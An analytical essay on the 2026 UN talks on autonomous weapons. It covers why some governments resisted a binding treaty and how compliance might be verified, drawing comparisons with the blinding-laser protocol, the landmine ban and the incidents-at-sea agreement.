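Countries at UN talks agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The mandate therefore allows for a treaty but doesn't guarantee one. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) nevertheless called the next stage formal negotiations, which is more than those delegations accepted.

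The voting rule probably matters more than the choice of verb, because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus and any one government can stop the rest. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Those three governments can refuse again in 2028.

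In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and needs only a majority to pass a resolution. The ICRC described it as a call "to negotiate an instrument", and an instrument need not be binding. General Assembly resolutions on such matters don't bind anyone, so a government gives up little by voting for one. The 163 also include at least 35 states that aren't parties to the convention. The vote is good evidence that most states want rules, but weak evidence of what the main builders of these weapons would accept.

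LB.ua reported that Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. This is striking because its army depends so heavily on drones. Its government may think a protocol would restrain Russia more than Ukraine, or it may have expected Russia to block one anyway.

### Why some governments resisted

According to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that existing law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It agreed that people should control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It also claimed that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians, much as Ronald Arkin hopes.

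In September, the American delegation objected more to the timing. It wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, and on when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it. It proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to these weapons. India warned against stigmatising new technology or obstructing legitimate research. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept, and didn't say whether it wanted a treaty.

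It is hard to tell how much of this is legal concern and how much is a wish to avoid limits. The question about modified weapons is legitimate, and France, which was willing to negotiate, raised it too. But Austria told the same meeting that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle it. Russia has also used procedure to slow the talks. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules for that year's meeting unless observers faced restrictions.

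The search for consensus weakened the text. The December 2025 draft would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. By July that limit had been removed, and the ICRC asked governments to restore it. Austria said a few delegations brought further fundamental changes in the last week, and that important paragraphs were removed.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, either by majority vote or just among themselves. The rules would probably be stronger, but the countries that most need to follow them probably wouldn't join. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them elsewhere for roughly this reason.

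### One drone, two programs

Cold War treaties mostly limited things that satellites or inspectors could count, such as missile silos and radars. Autonomy is much harder to count because software can add it without changing how a weapon looks. A technician can load new software overnight onto a piloted drone with a camera and a good processor, and the next day it can search a road by itself. A drone with terminal guidance can already recognise a lorry and steer into it, so much of what the update adds is permission to choose which lorry to hit.

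Robert in den Bosch put on record the understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do. This makes an inspector's job somewhat easier, because the inspector would have to find the search software, not prove that anybody had used it. But an army could delete the software before a visit and reload it afterwards.

Inspection can also expose weaknesses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in a 2020 article that states often reject arms control because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also help an enemy plan an attack. For example, an inspector who studies a drone's image recogniser learns what it fails to recognise, and can then advise their own government on decoys.

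### Sealed records of each attack

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armies could prove human control of their weapons without revealing secrets. For every attack, the army would record what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when. It would then calculate a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file. Changing one pixel of the recorded video changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash.

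The army would send only the hash to an international body and keep the recording. If a drone hit a bus, investigators could later ask for the recording of that attack and check that it matched the hash. They would find out if the army had no recording or had edited it after sending the hash.

This would miss a recording that was false from the start, such as one of a soldier pressing a button that isn't connected to anything. It would also miss officers who approve every recommendation in 20 seconds, unless somebody examined the times. And it would reveal nothing about weapons that an army had built but not yet used.

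Attacks that an army never recorded are a more obvious gap, but wreckage would help investigators find them. If an army leaves 5% of its attacks out of the records and investigators recover 50 identifiable drones at random, they have about a 92% chance of finding at least one with no record. However, honest armies lose files too. If jamming and destroyed command posts wipe out 3% of ordinary recordings, one missing file is weak evidence of concealment, and investigators would need hundreds of wrecks to distinguish 3% from 5%.

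### Limits on size, warheads and antennas

Governments could instead limit features that an inspector can see and measure. For example, they could ban any autonomous weapon lighter than 50 kilograms. A 40-foot shipping container can carry about 26 tonnes, so it would hold at most about 520 legal weapons, rather than the million smaller ones that worry Stuart Russell. Under such a ban, a factory making palm-sized drones with explosive charges would be hard to explain, and exporters could not advertise the drones openly.

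A size limit would do little about larger weapons. A 50-kilogram drone with a fragmentation warhead can kill a crowd, and it might be just as bad at recognising a surrender. The limit would also cover useful defences such as the JEDI interceptor, so it would need an exception for weapons that attack only aircraft. Armies would then have thousands of small drones that could legally choose their own targets in the air, and only software would prevent their use against targets on the ground.

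A ban on small drones with human pilots would be easier to check, but no army would accept it now. The limit would therefore have to apply only to autonomous drones, and checking it would still require telling which drones are autonomous.

Another rule could require every attack drone to have a radio or cable link to an operator. Investigators could have applied this rule to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, which apparently had no antenna. They would still have to allow for cruise missiles and other weapons that fly to a fixed point without contact with an operator. An army could also comply by fitting a cheap antenna and never using it.

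### Watching the tests

Inspectors could attend the trials of a new weapon, cut its radio link, and see whether it stops or searches for a target. They could also put heated mannequins on the road, some with their arms raised in surrender. The elements the ICRC examined in August 2026 already required states to test in realistic and varied conditions, but left the testing to the states themselves.

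Such a visit would be good for catching carelessness, such as a stop button that didn't work or a weapon that confused buses with lorries when the sun was low. It would be much less likely to catch deliberate cheating. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. Programming a drone to do the same would be much easier, since it could, for example, check whether its coordinates match the test range.

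Inspectors could reduce this problem by comparing a hash of the software they tested with hashes of the software on drones picked at random from army stores. But this only works if the software stays the same for a while. An army that updates its drones every two weeks will have installed about six new versions by the end of a three-month inspection. Until governments agree on when a modified weapon needs a new review, a certificate might cover software that drones at the front no longer use.

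One compromise would be to freeze the part of the program that decides whether the drone may attack without an operator, and let engineers change the rest freely. Inspectors would have much less code to compare, and less reason to look at the image recogniser. But engineers may not be able to keep the two parts separate in a drone built from commercial components. A dishonest government could also still replace all the software in wartime.

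These methods work better together, because a government would have to fake its records, its tests and the contents of its wreckage consistently. Even so, they seem able to detect a large programme lasting months but not to prevent an overnight switch. Whether that is enough depends on how much an army would gain from the switch before its enemy could respond.

### Why the ban on blinding lasers held

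In 1995 the parties to the same convention adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban, although a Chinese company had been advertising such a weapon for export that year. The protocol has no inspections, and no army is known to have used such a laser on a large scale since.

The ban on blinding lasers probably held because armies gave up very little. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke weakens it, and a soldier who can aim one at somebody's eyes can usually shoot that person instead. Armies kept the lasers they cared about, including range-finders and bomb-guidance lasers. Many officers also found deliberate blinding repugnant. A violation would have been easy to notice, because field hospitals would be treating many soldiers with the same retinal burns.

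The protocol shows that states can ban one use of a technology while keeping the rest, which is what supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want. The cases are otherwise quite different, because armies already use autonomous weapons and expect a great deal from them. Victims' injuries also can't show whether a weapon was autonomous, since a drone that chose its target leaves the same wounds as one flown by a pilot.

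### Why some countries left the landmine treaty

The landmine ban is a closer match. In 1996 the convention's parties could agree only on tighter restrictions, so Canada invited willing governments to write a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention. 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out, but members later destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States hardly used such mines for decades after 1991, so the treaty seems to have influenced some countries that never joined.

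After Russia laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine, five countries bordering Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. The last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. A member at war cannot leave until the war ends, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

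The five left because the neighbour they feared had never joined, and because they came to think that mines would help stop an invasion. Better inspections would not have kept them in, since none of them left over cheating by another member. Robert Work's commission would presumably see this as confirming its warning, since a treaty without Russia lasted on Russia's borders only until members there felt seriously threatened. But more than 150 countries remain in the treaty, and most of them don't have a neighbour like Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might do similar good in much of the world but fail where a large war is most likely.

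Software also changes how quickly a country can field a banned weapon after leaving a treaty. Finland has to manufacture new mines, which takes many months and gives its neighbours some warning. An army with 100,000 ordinary guided drones could load search software onto a large share of them within days. That speed makes cheating more tempting but also less harmful, because the victim can update its own drones almost as quickly if it has kept the software in a laboratory. A treaty that banned deployment but permitted research would therefore be safer to join than one that banned both, though each side would worry about what the other had ready.

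### Keeping people in control of nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made similar commitments alongside the United States in 2022.

The two presidents could agree because neither gave up anything he wanted. Leaders already have strong reasons not to let a program start a nuclear war. For the same reason, the statement probably changed little. It is one sentence with no definitions, no inspections and no legal force. It does not cover AI that analyses warnings or advises a president who has ten minutes to decide, and a leader who simply accepts such advice would still comply with the statement. Russia's nuclear underwater drone would arguably comply too if a person ordered its launch, even though it might be impossible to recall.

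Officials could build on the sentence without inspections by agreeing that at least two independent kinds of sensor must confirm an attack before anyone recommends a launch. They could also describe to each other how their officers check for false alarms. Stanislav Petrov made roughly that check in 1983. Neither side could verify the other's description, but each would have good reason to follow the rule anyway.

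### Sparing people as targets

The ICRC proposed that the Geneva text ban autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

A rule that weapons must spare people is easier to test than a rule about meaningful control, because testers can see whether a weapon attacks a mannequin. Compliance is still hard to check in a captured drone, because a drone has to recognise people in order to spare them. Investigators who find a program that detects people cannot tell from this alone whether it was there to stop attacks or to start them, and the difference may be one line of code.

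Armies would lose less from this rule than from a wider ban, since they could keep their interceptors and piloted drones. It would mostly hurt an army with few troops trying to hold a long front against infantry under heavy jamming. That describes Ukraine fairly well, and the need to hold a long front with few troops is also why several of Russia's neighbours wanted to be able to use mines again. Of the narrower deals, this one seems the most valuable for civilians and is probably the hardest to get Russia to sign.

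### Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, after years in which their warships had harassed and sometimes collided with each other. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks, but it did not limit weapons. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous craft.

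Such an agreement might require uncrewed boats and aircraft to broadcast that they are uncrewed, stay at least a kilometre from foreign warships, and never return fire on a crewed vessel without a human order. Altmann and Sauer imagined a case where one swarm mistakes sunlight for a rocket flame. A rule against firing on anything more than a kilometre away could keep that mistake from spreading.

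Navies could check most of these rules without access to each other's software, because each can record on its own radar how close the other's boats come. The rule on returning fire would be harder to check before an incident, but exercises would give some idea of whether a navy would follow it. Navies would ignore these rules in a war, so the rules would not protect soldiers or civilians once fighting began. The United States and China could probably agree on them sooner than on a treaty, and the American offer of voluntary exchanges would be a reasonable place to start.

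### Results that could change minds

Governments could find out fairly cheaply whether inspection works. One country could prepare 40 drones, load search software onto 20 of them, and hide the software as well as it could. Inspectors from another country would have a week to say which 20 had it. Guessing would classify about 20 of the 40 drones correctly. If the inspectors got 36 or more right in several such trials, it would be much harder to argue that nobody can verify a ban. The organisers should also give the inspectors' notes to a team that builds decoys. If the decoys then worked much better than before, military planners would have a good reason to keep inspectors out.

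People who want to build quickly argue partly that Russia and China would not keep a promise to limit these weapons. They should also reconsider if either country accepted inspections of even one type of weapon on its own territory. A Chinese signature on an agreement without inspections would be a much weaker reason to reconsider.

If inspectors did no better than chance in the trials, supporters of a treaty should expect less from verification. They could still want a ban, since the laser protocol has lasted three decades without inspections, but they would have to rely on armies seeing little advantage in breaking the ban. A ceasefire in Ukraine would be a harder test. If both sides agreed not to use weapons that search for people, and investigators kept finding such weapons in fresh wreckage along the ceasefire line, a wider treaty with the same wording would be unlikely to restrain either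 side in the next war.
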